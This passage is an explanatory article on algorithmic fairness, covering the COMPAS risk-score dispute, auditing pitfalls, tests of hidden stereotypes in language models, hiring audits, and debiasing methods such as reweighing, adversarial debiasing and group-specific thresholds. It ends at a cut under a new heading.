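The theorems came out of a dispute about COMPAS, software made by Northpointe that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida uses its scores, which run from 1 to 10, mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation, journalists obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as high risk.

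| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have a low-risk score. Northpointe replied that the software satisfied equal precision, so a high-risk label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. In ProPublica's figures, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants with that label were arrested again. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated by race.

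Both sides described the same table. Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, software with equal precision must have unequal error rates of some kind. But these constraints did not determine the exact error rates. If false negative rates had also been equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the white rate, but it was 1.9 times. Much of the difference between these ratios arose because the same cut-off, applied to both groups, flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

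Every way of closing the gap involves a trade-off. If the false positive rate for Black defendants were lowered to the rate for white defendants while precision stayed equal, the software would miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up equal precision, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. She also considers a simple policy in which everyone labelled high-risk gets a longer penalty. If the extra penalty were a year, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who did not reoffend.

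ProPublica's data also contained a processing error that inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1 per cent. The correct rate was 36.2 per cent, according to *PropPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error affected precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But Fabris and colleagues question whether COMPAS, the second most popular dataset in their survey with 81 uses, is a suitable general test of fairness methods.

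### When the data mislead the audit

The COMPAS figures count arrests, but courts want to predict crime. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the difference distorts the fairness measures as well.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, 50 of whom reoffend. In each group, a model flags 40 of the reoffenders and 10 of the people who don't reoffend, so it treats the groups identically. But police patrol group A's neighbourhood more, and they catch 80 per cent of its reoffenders and only 40 per cent of group B's, whether or not the model flagged them.

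| | True value, both groups | Group A in the records | Group B in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% | 42.5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 64% | 32% |

An auditor who trusted the arrest records would conclude that the model was unfair to the group that police watch less. The same distortion could hide a real bias against group A. Likewise, an audit that used cost as the outcome would have missed the bias in the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. The selection rate is unaffected because it does not use the outcome, but for the same reason it can mask differences in errors, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes.

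Accurate and representative data can also mislead. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups if the groups differ. If the risk of a disease depends only on age, and one group has more middle-aged patients, whose risk is close to 50 per cent, any model will make more mistakes in that group because those patients are the hardest to predict. An auditor can check for this by reweighting one group to match the other's age mix before comparing them. If the gap disappears, it came from age and not from the model handling one group worse. But when the data omit some people, as Frank's records omit the later performance of those he rejected, even this comparison may be invalid unless the auditor knows how the selection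 worked.

In small groups, a gap in outcomes can easily arise by chance. If an auditor splits 1,000 people by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, the 40 resulting subgroups have 25 members on average. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a gap must be before chance becomes an implausible explanation. If a model rejects 30 per cent of people overall, it has to reject at least 6 members of a group of 10. If it rejects 90 per cent overall, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group with fewer than 35 members, even when the model rejects all of them. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 40 subgroups at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about two to look unfairly treated, even if the model is perfectly fair.

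*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot explain. The score is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 12 points with an interval from 4 to 20 counts as 4, while the same gap with an interval from −3 to 27 counts as zero. This keeps developers from trying to fix gaps that may be only noise, but a small minority could face a large, real disadvantage and still score zero because the group is too small to assess.

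Combining attributes also makes the measures harder to reconcile. Bell and colleagues show that when groups are defined by both race and sex, such as Black women and white men, the largest difference in base rates between groups is at least as large as when they are defined by race or sex alone. When the difference is larger, fewer models nearly satisfy every condition.

### Choosing a measure

Since no model can satisfy every measure of fairness, somebody has to choose among them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice on what the prediction is for. In a screening test that leads to a second look, the serious mistake is missing someone, so equal false negative rates may matter most. When a court decides whether to detain people, a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. A doctor who applies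 one cut-off to every patient needs a calibrated score. This advice is sensible, but a single prediction can serve several purposes, as the school's flag did.

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* reports that organisations tend to choose fairness measures according to legal requirements or habit, and commonly treat a ratio of selection rates above 0.8 as fair, a threshold from American employment guidelines. People outside the field seem to want more than one measure. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how stakeholders assess a credit model, ten participants used three measures, eight used two and two used four. Counterfactual fairness and other individual measures were popular with participants, whereas AI experts often prefer statistical parity, which is easier to implement.

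Testing a model against more measures cannot certify that it is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can pass any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. However, the theorem counts any average difference between the groups as a possible violation. This includes differences that might not matter to anyone, such as how far two groups of loan applicants commute, so people still have to decide which differences are unjust.

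The group measures above all compare rates, so a model can close a gap by treating every group equally badly. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) lists alternatives to equality from political philosophy, such as judging a model by how well the worst-off group does, or giving extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged groups. These require the auditor to decide how good or bad each outcome is for the people affected, which error rates don't measure.

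An auditor should also apply the chosen measure to the people whom the model would replace. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem holds for any method of assigning risk, including human judgement, so unequal error rates in a model do not show that the old process was better. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how Amsterdam made this comparison. The city compared the share of all members of each group who were wrongly flagged, and found that its caseworkers' mistakes fell on different groups from the model's.

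Comparing a model with officials is difficult because officials rarely write down a probability. The comparison is also affected by the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the cases that officials chose to check. An office can address this by also checking a small random sample of cases, which shows how often both the staff and the model miss someone.

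## How are hidden stereotypes in language models detected?

Measures such as the false positive rate compare a model's decisions with what happened, but a chatbot's answers often have no such outcome. Asking a chatbot about its attitudes also reveals little, because developers train chatbots to avoid prejudiced statements. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on BBQ, a benchmark that describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them didn't work hard enough to keep a job. When the description gave no grounds for an answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time. But when the researchers had it sort 16 words between "white" and "black", it put all eight pleasant words under "white" and all eight unpleasant ones under "black".

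The sorting task is adapted from the Implicit Association Test. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) divides such indirect tests into three kinds, which measure a model's word associations, the text it writes or the decisions it makes.

### Distances between words

The first tests of this kind measured embeddings, the lists of numbers a model learns, one for each word. An embedding of 300 numbers defines an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words' contexts are. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

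Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan turned this into the Word-Embedding Association Test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), and published a journal version in 2017. They used ready-made embeddings computed from about 840 billion words of web text, and took their word lists from psychologists' studies of people. One test used eight male names (such as John and Greg), eight female names (such as Amy and Donna), eight career words (such as "salary" and "office") and eight family words (such as "home" and "wedding"). The method has three steps.

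1. For each name w, take its average cosine with the career words and subtract its average cosine with the family words. The result, s(w), is positive if the name is closer to careers.
2. Subtract the average s of the female names from the average s of the male names.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of s across all 16 names.

effect size = (mean s of male names − mean s of female names) ÷ standard deviation of s over all names

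Suppose the male names average 0.06 and the female names −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.055. The effect size is then 0.10 ÷ 0.055, or about 1.8. The real embeddings gave 1.81. To check whether this could be due to chance, the researchers compared the actual grouping with the other ways of splitting the names into two sets of eight. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 12,870 possible splits gave a larger difference.

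The effect size of 1.81 is close to the maximum of 2. It measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate and is a poor guide to how far apart they are. If every male name scored 0.001 and every female name −0.001, the effect size would be 2. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also warn against comparing their figures with those from human tests, where the subjects are people rather than words.

The same method found that White Americans' names were closer to pleasant words than Black Americans' names (effect size 1.41), just as flowers were closer than insects (1.50). It also picked up accurate information. Across 50 occupations, how strongly an occupation's name was associated with women correlated at .90 with the actual share of women in the job. The test therefore can't distinguish a prejudice from a fact about the labour market. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that no purely algorithmic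 method could, because an association is a prejudice by virtue of the harm it does.

### From embeddings to chatbots

Companies often keep the embeddings inside their chatbots private. Even when researchers can get them, bias in these internal representations may not predict bias in how the model performs tasks. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) cites several studies in which the two did not reliably correlate.

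Bai and colleagues therefore moved the test into the prompt. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and had it write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. If the list mixes family words and work words, the score is

bias = share of Julia's words that are about family + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means it showed no overall tendency, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned each of 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". It gave "girl" five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two arts subjects, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. The list of pleasant and unpleasant words scored 1.

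The researchers tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, and four smaller systems based on Meta's Llama. They used 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and varied the words, their order and the instructions. On average the models followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes, with the largest biases on race. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

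A second test measured bias in decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. When it matched a Black and a White candidate to secretary and executive jobs, it more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job. The eight models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 topics, but their decisions were less consistent than their word associations, and they refused to answer about a fifth of the decision prompts.

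Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt to find out whether the associations predicted the decisions. Each one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the chance of a stereotyped decision would be about 60 per cent at a score of 0.43 and 73 per cent at a score of 1.

The design probably exaggerates this link. A language model generates each word from the text so far, so once GPT-4 has written "management – Ben", it may choose Ben for the management workshop partly because of that earlier text. The decisions also closely matched the word lists, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The result is reasonable evidence that associations and decisions are linked within one conversation, but much weaker evidence that a word test predicts what a model will do with a real job application.

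### Do the tests create the bias?

The word test makes a model choose between two names, with no option for "neither". This can inflate the size of the results, because a model that always writes the more probable name produces the same list whether its preference is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. The forced choice can't explain the direction of the results, since a model that chose names at random would score about zero on average.

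GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues described only one person at a time and had it answer yes or no. It agreed 91 per cent of the time that female students should study science, and 100 per cent of the time that they should study the humanities.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) argues that researchers can easily find prompts that produce a large effect because they have no agreed set to sample from. She adds that a model needs some associations between groups and activities, for example to know that in many countries men have historically worked outside the home more than women. She suggests giving more weight to tasks that people often use models for, such as ranking résumés, and comparing the model with the people who would otherwise do them.

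*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the forced-choice problem by always allowing "Unknown" as an answer. The researchers adapted questions from BBQ, replacing labels such as "old man" with "Person A" and adding cues from which a reader could infer the group. For example, Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin. The question might then be which of them has trouble remembering things. The researchers took 140 candidate cues from a database of common associations and kept the 60 whose meaning human annotators agreed on. They also removed questions that a cue might legitimately help to answer.

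The bias score counts only guesses, meaning answers other than "Unknown":

bias = share of answers that are guesses × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

The table gives results for questions where "Unknown" was the right answer. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download.

| Model | Correct, group stated | Correct, group implied | Bias, group stated | Bias, group implied |
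|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models (average) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The open-weight models were about six times as biased when the group was implied rather than stated. They guessed on 73 per cent of the questions, and judging by the scores, roughly 71 per cent of those guesses fitted the stereotype. GPT-5 mini, a closed model, guessed on 58 per cent of the questions, but only about 58 per cent of its guesses fitted the stereotype. Not all three closed models showed the wide gap between stated and implied groups, and two had slightly lower bias scores when the group was implied. The researchers tested the closed models on only 600 questions, though, and all three are the small, cheap versions in their families.

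When the researchers replaced the cues with irrelevant facts, such as who had a blue pen, the open-weight models gave the right answer at least 93 per cent of the time, so extra detail in the prompt did not cause the guessing. But some of the guessing may come from misunderstanding the task. Adding an instruction to be fair and five worked examples raised the share of correct answers to 89 per cent and cut average bias from 0.31 to 0.06.

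Bias also varied a lot between topics. In the open-weight models, it averaged 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for poverty, 0.30 for age and 0.11 for religion. The benchmark doesn't cover race because annotators didn't agree on any of the proposed cues for it.

### Dialect as a cue

The way a person writes often signals their race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects without being told anything else about them. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a sentence of the form "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to continuations such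 as "intelligent" or "lazy". If "lazy" was more probable after the first version than the second, the model associated that word with African American English. Results were similar overall for unpaired tweets, which could differ in topic as well as grammar.

"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for stereotypes about speakers of African American English. The adjectives that the older models associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had also chosen for Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive when the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, but all negative when it contained only the dialect.

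The difference between open and hidden stereotypes seems to come partly from how developers train chatbots. GPT-3.5, unlike GPT-3, learned from people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, open stereotypes became more favourable, rising from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while dialect stereotypes hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the people who filter training text and rate answers recognise and remove open racism. But few look for prejudice against a dialect, and common rating datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

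The researchers then gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted the defendant 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. Experiments with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general dislike of dialects or mistakes could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

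Courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, so these percentages don't predict anything about real trials. The comparison between dialects is still informative because the paired tweets have the same meaning. The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and later models may behave differently.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested how newer models' responses vary with the user's stated identity or dialect. They asked Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B to finish Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, he gave no identity but wrote the instruction in African American, Singaporean or standard English. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, and gave them answers less similar to the Wikipedia text. They almost never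 refused prompts in African American or Singaporean English. Their answers to those prompts were closer to the Wikipedia text than their answers to standard English prompts, but more negative in tone on sensitive topics.

Dialect therefore seemed to help the user in one way and harm them in another. This is compatible with Hofmann's findings, since answering someone's question is a different task from judging their character. The newer result also depends on a single instruction per dialect, which the researchers wrote with a language model's help, so it may partly reflect the wording, such as the casual "Yo" that opens the African American version.

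### Screening job applications

Some employers use AI to screen job applicants. Auditors can test language models with the method economists use on human employers, submitting pairs of applications with equal qualifications but different names. In one such experiment on employers, with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the rate of replies by 2.1 percentage points.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the experiment on employers with 14 language models. They wrote pairs of profiles, identical except for the name, for about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts and asked each model whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, yes or no. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference is 2.1 per cent of all pairs, about the same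 as for employers.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, whereas ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to reduce bias reversed its direction. That is plausible, but they tested only one older model and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

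A small average gap can hide many decisions that depend on the candidate's name. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, 3.0 percentage points in favour of Black names, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 15 per cent of pairs. Only the Black-named candidate got an interview in about 2,180 pairs, and only the White-named one did in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average.

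Several other audits found an advantage for women or minorities. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes a test that used eight versions of each real application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups. The models generally rated women and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites David Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women.

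Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found an advantage for men instead. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each version, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for the male versions.

However, besides the name, these versions also differed in pronouns, titles such as "Mr." and stereotyped descriptions, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". When the researchers gave both sexes the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of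 the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

The audits also measure different outputs. The interview audit measures recommendations, but a salary estimate may partly be a prediction of what employers would pay, and the model's training text reflects a world in which men earn more. A model could therefore favour women for interviews and still give men higher salary estimates. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.1 points in the interview audit, while a DeepSeek model in the salary audit gave men higher estimates.

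Other results depend on the kind of model and the prompt. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models that retrieve résumés by comparing embeddings favoured female names in only 11.1 per cent of cases. They also cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps.

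The choice of comparison can change what an audit finds. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to otherwise identical résumés without them. Some models gave lower scores to the named résumés, whether the name was male or female, and others gave them higher scores. An audit that compared only male and female names would have missed this difference, which matters if an employer receives some applications without names.

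A good result on one test is weak evidence about another. GPT-4 almost always declined to guess on BBQ but followed stereotypes when it sorted words. Keita and colleagues mention a study of three tasks in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers and largest in advice on negotiating a salary. To find out whether a screening tool is biased, an employer has to test it with the prompts and kinds of applications it will use, and vary more than the applicants' names. If Frank's firm changed only the names, a model that marks down applicants from a women's college could pass, because both versions of each application would list the same college.

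## How do debiasing methods work, and how well?

If Frank's firm finds that its screening program marks down women, it can change the training data, the training process or the program's outputs. Such technical changes are called debiasing. Changing the data works with almost any type of model, but Ferrara notes that there is often no guarantee about how much accuracy the model will lose. Changing the training process typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Changing the outputs avoids retraining, so a firm can do it even with a model it bought.

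### Reweighing the training data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, consider an employment bureau whose records favour White men for senior posts. One of their methods, reweighing, keeps every label as it is but gives each past case a weight, so that group and label become statistically independent:

w = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

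The numerator is the share of records that a combination, such as hired women, would make up if hiring were unrelated to sex, and the denominator is the share it actually makes up.

Suppose Frank hired 30 of the 50 men in his files and 10 of the 50 women. Half the applicants are men and he hired 40 per cent overall, so if sex made no difference, hired men would make up 20 per cent of the files. They make up 30 per cent, so each hired man gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 0.67.

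| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men rejected | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Women hired | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Women rejected | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

In the weighted data, Frank hired 40 per cent of each sex. When a model trains on these data, a mistake about a hired woman counts three times as much as one about a hired man.

The weights make a large difference to the nearest-neighbour program. Without them, the chance of a recommendation is about 6 per cent for an applicant whose five nearest neighbours are all women and 68 per cent for one whose neighbours are all men. With them, the chances are 26 and 34 per cent respectively, because two hired women (total weight 4) now outvote three rejected women (2.25), while two rejected men (3) outvote three hired men (2).

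Reweighing can also leave decisions unchanged. Suppose the only feature is experience, which 40 of the men and 10 of the women have. Frank hired 28 of the experienced men and 6 of the experienced women, along with 2 inexperienced men and 4 inexperienced women. After reweighing, a model estimates a 59 per cent chance of hiring for experienced applicants and 19 per cent for the others. If it recommends everyone above 50 per cent, it picks 80 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, just as it would without the weights. Reweighing removes the overall link between sex and hiring in the training data, but experience still predicts hiring, and more of the men have it. Whether this gap is unfair depends on whether the job requires experience.

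Kamiran and Calders also describe two alternatives. "Massaging" changes the labels of the cases closest to the borderline, here by marking ten hired men as rejected and ten rejected women as hired. Sampling duplicates some cases and drops others until the numbers match the last column of the table. In their experiments, massaging and a version of sampling that favours borderline cases reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy.

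Balanced data can give false reassurance, though. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

### Changing how the model learns

Training normally adjusts a model to make as few errors as possible. A fairness constraint adds a penalty for unequal treatment, so that training minimises

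error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one version of a model is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants and has a gap of 20 percentage points in selection rates, while another is wrong about 12 per cent and has a gap of 5 points. Training selects the first version if λ is below about 0.13 and the second if it is above. The formula doesn't determine λ, so the developer has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept for a smaller gap.

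Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the fixed penalty with a second model, the adversary. It would work as follows at Frank's firm.

1. The main model gives each past applicant a score.
2. The adversary sees only the score and guesses the applicant's sex.
3. The adversary adjusts itself to guess better.
4. The main model adjusts itself to predict hiring well while making the adversary guess worse.

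The two models repeat these steps many times. If even a capable adversary finally does no better than chance at guessing a person's sex, men and women have the same distribution of scores, and any single cut-off will select the same share of each. To aim for equal error rates instead, the developer also gives the adversary the true outcome. The score then improves the adversary's guesses only if scores differ between men and women who had the same outcome.

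If the groups' base rates really differ, a score that contains no information about group membership has to be wrong about some people. In the school example, more pupils fail in group A than in group B, so even a perfect prediction would help the adversary guess a pupil's group, and training would penalise it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing demographic information can create new bias.

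### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the trained model unchanged and adjust how an organisation uses the model's scores. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who scores at least 60, and this cut-off accepts 80 per cent of the White applicants who would repay but only 60 per cent of the Black applicants who would. If a cut-off of 50 would accept 80 per cent of the Black applicants who would repay, the bank can use 50 for Black applicants and keep 60 for White applicants. Applicants who would repay then have the same chance of a loan in both groups, a condition that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity.

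Equalising both kinds of error is harder, and can require random decisions. The school's model finds 80 per cent of failing pupils in both groups, but it wrongly flags 20 per cent of passing pupils in group A and only 5 per cent in group B. If the school has only the flags and not the underlying scores, the solution with the fewest mistakes leaves the predictions for group A unchanged and makes those for group B worse. The school removes the flag from a random 4 per cent of flagged pupils in group B and flags a random 16 per cent of the others. It still finds 16 of the 20 failing pupils in group B, but it now wrongly flags 16 passing pupils instead of 4.

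Hardt and colleagues defend this kind of result as an incentive to collect better information about the group whose outcomes are harder to predict, since an organisation cannot benefit from predicting well for only the other group. The school could avoid the random flags by finding features that predict results in group A more accurately. Until it does, 12 more pupils in group B could lose a place in the advanced class.

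The method uses only people's scores, groups and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics on these variables. The method therefore can't distinguish a gap that comes from a relevant qualification from one that comes from a proxy.

All three methods need to know who belongs to which group, although at different times.

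| Method | Group needed for training or fitting | Group needed for each new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Yes | No |
| Adversarial debiasing | Yes | No |
| Separate thresholds | Yes | Yes |

Frank's firm deleted sex from its files in order to be fair, so it would have to restore the column before using any of these methods. Separate thresholds also treat applicants differently because of a protected attribute, which may be illegal.

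### What the methods achieve in comparisons

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on predictions of income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and health care needs. They combined five datasets with four kinds of model and ran each method 20 times on each task. The table shows averages over the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute. "Selected" means the model predicted the favourable outcome, and "deserving" people are those who actually had that outcome.

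| Method | Favoured group, selected | Other group, selected | Favoured group, deserving people selected | Other group, deserving people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Equalising error rates after training | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

Reweighing cut the difference between the average selection rates from 14.1 to 6.1 percentage points, and adversarial debiasing cut it to 10.8. Reweighing was also more dependable. It raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate in 21 of the 32 tasks and never clearly lowered it, while adversarial debiasing raised it in 16 and lowered it in 4.

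The gains came partly from selecting fewer people from the favoured group, whose selection rate fell significantly in 52 per cent of cases across all eight methods. Earlier studies of image and text models had found methods that did worse, closing gaps by making predictions less accurate for everyone. Chen and colleagues also applied MirrorFair, one of the newest methods, only to the disadvantaged group. This kept that group's gains without reducing the favoured group's benefits, and raised the overall selection rate by only about one percentage point. A lender could accommodate that increase by making more loans, but an employer with ten vacancies could not hire more than ten people.

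Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reducing bias on one protected attribute sometimes increased it on another. A firm that reduces sex bias in its model should therefore recheck the model for race and age bias.

The reported loss of accuracy is often small. *BiasGuard* (2025) found that separate thresholds lowered accuracy by 0.63 per cent and that another method applied after training lowered it by 0.21 per cent. Its own method lowered accuracy by 0.09 per cent, but the developers of that method made this comparison themselves.

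Measured accuracy can also be misleading, because the test data usually contain the same bias as the training data. Kamiran and Calders, for example, always tested their models on unmodified records. If Frank rejected a qualified woman, recommending her counts as an error. Some of the measured loss of accuracy may therefore come from models no longer repeating Frank's mistakes.

No debiasing method works best on every dataset. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 datasets and compared seven methods in 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes. They ran each method and an unmodified baseline five times per combination, for a total of 5,440 models. The methods often changed a score by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger improvements in fairness tended to come with lower accuracy, particularly for adversarial debiasing. The ranking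 of the methods varied a lot between datasets. Every method's results depended in part on how well the other columns predicted the protected attribute, so a firm could get some idea of how well debiasing might work by checking for these proxies first.

Results are less stable on small datasets. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* includes a dataset with only 400 test cases, where retraining from a different random start changed some fairness measures about as much as switching methods did.

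Narla looked at separate thresholds in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending. The thresholds narrowed the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where selection rates had initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where they had differed by less than 5 points. The five failures with large initial gaps all became improvements when Narla either ignored very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. A model usually looks more accurate on its own training data, so thresholds that work well there may fail on new applicants.

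Narla also found that the software gave different answers in otherwise identical runs, because it chose between cut-offs at random for some people. Two identical applicants from the same group could therefore get different decisions. A company can make the results repeatable by using the same random numbers each time, but the choice between the two applicants is still arbitrary.

Sometimes a debiasing step does almost nothing. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines software that warns colleges about students at risk, where an outside vendor controls the model. Correcting the outputs for gender changed none of the 42,138 predictions, while correcting for age changed about 86 and correcting for residency changed 706. After the gender correction, 87.8 per cent of women and 77.0 per cent of men still received a positive prediction. A college could truthfully report that it had applied bias mitigation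 even though the predictions for men and women had not changed.

Most comparisons split one dataset at random into training and test cases, so the people in the test resemble those in the training data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work for next year's applicants, or for applicants in another city. Amsterdam's welfare office put reweighing to a harder test by using it in a live service. Narla simulated a gradual return of bias after deployment to test a monitoring system, but did not observe such a return in practice.

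None of these methods can correct a label that measures the wrong thing. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied already predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so equalising its errors would have done little for the sicker Black patients.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

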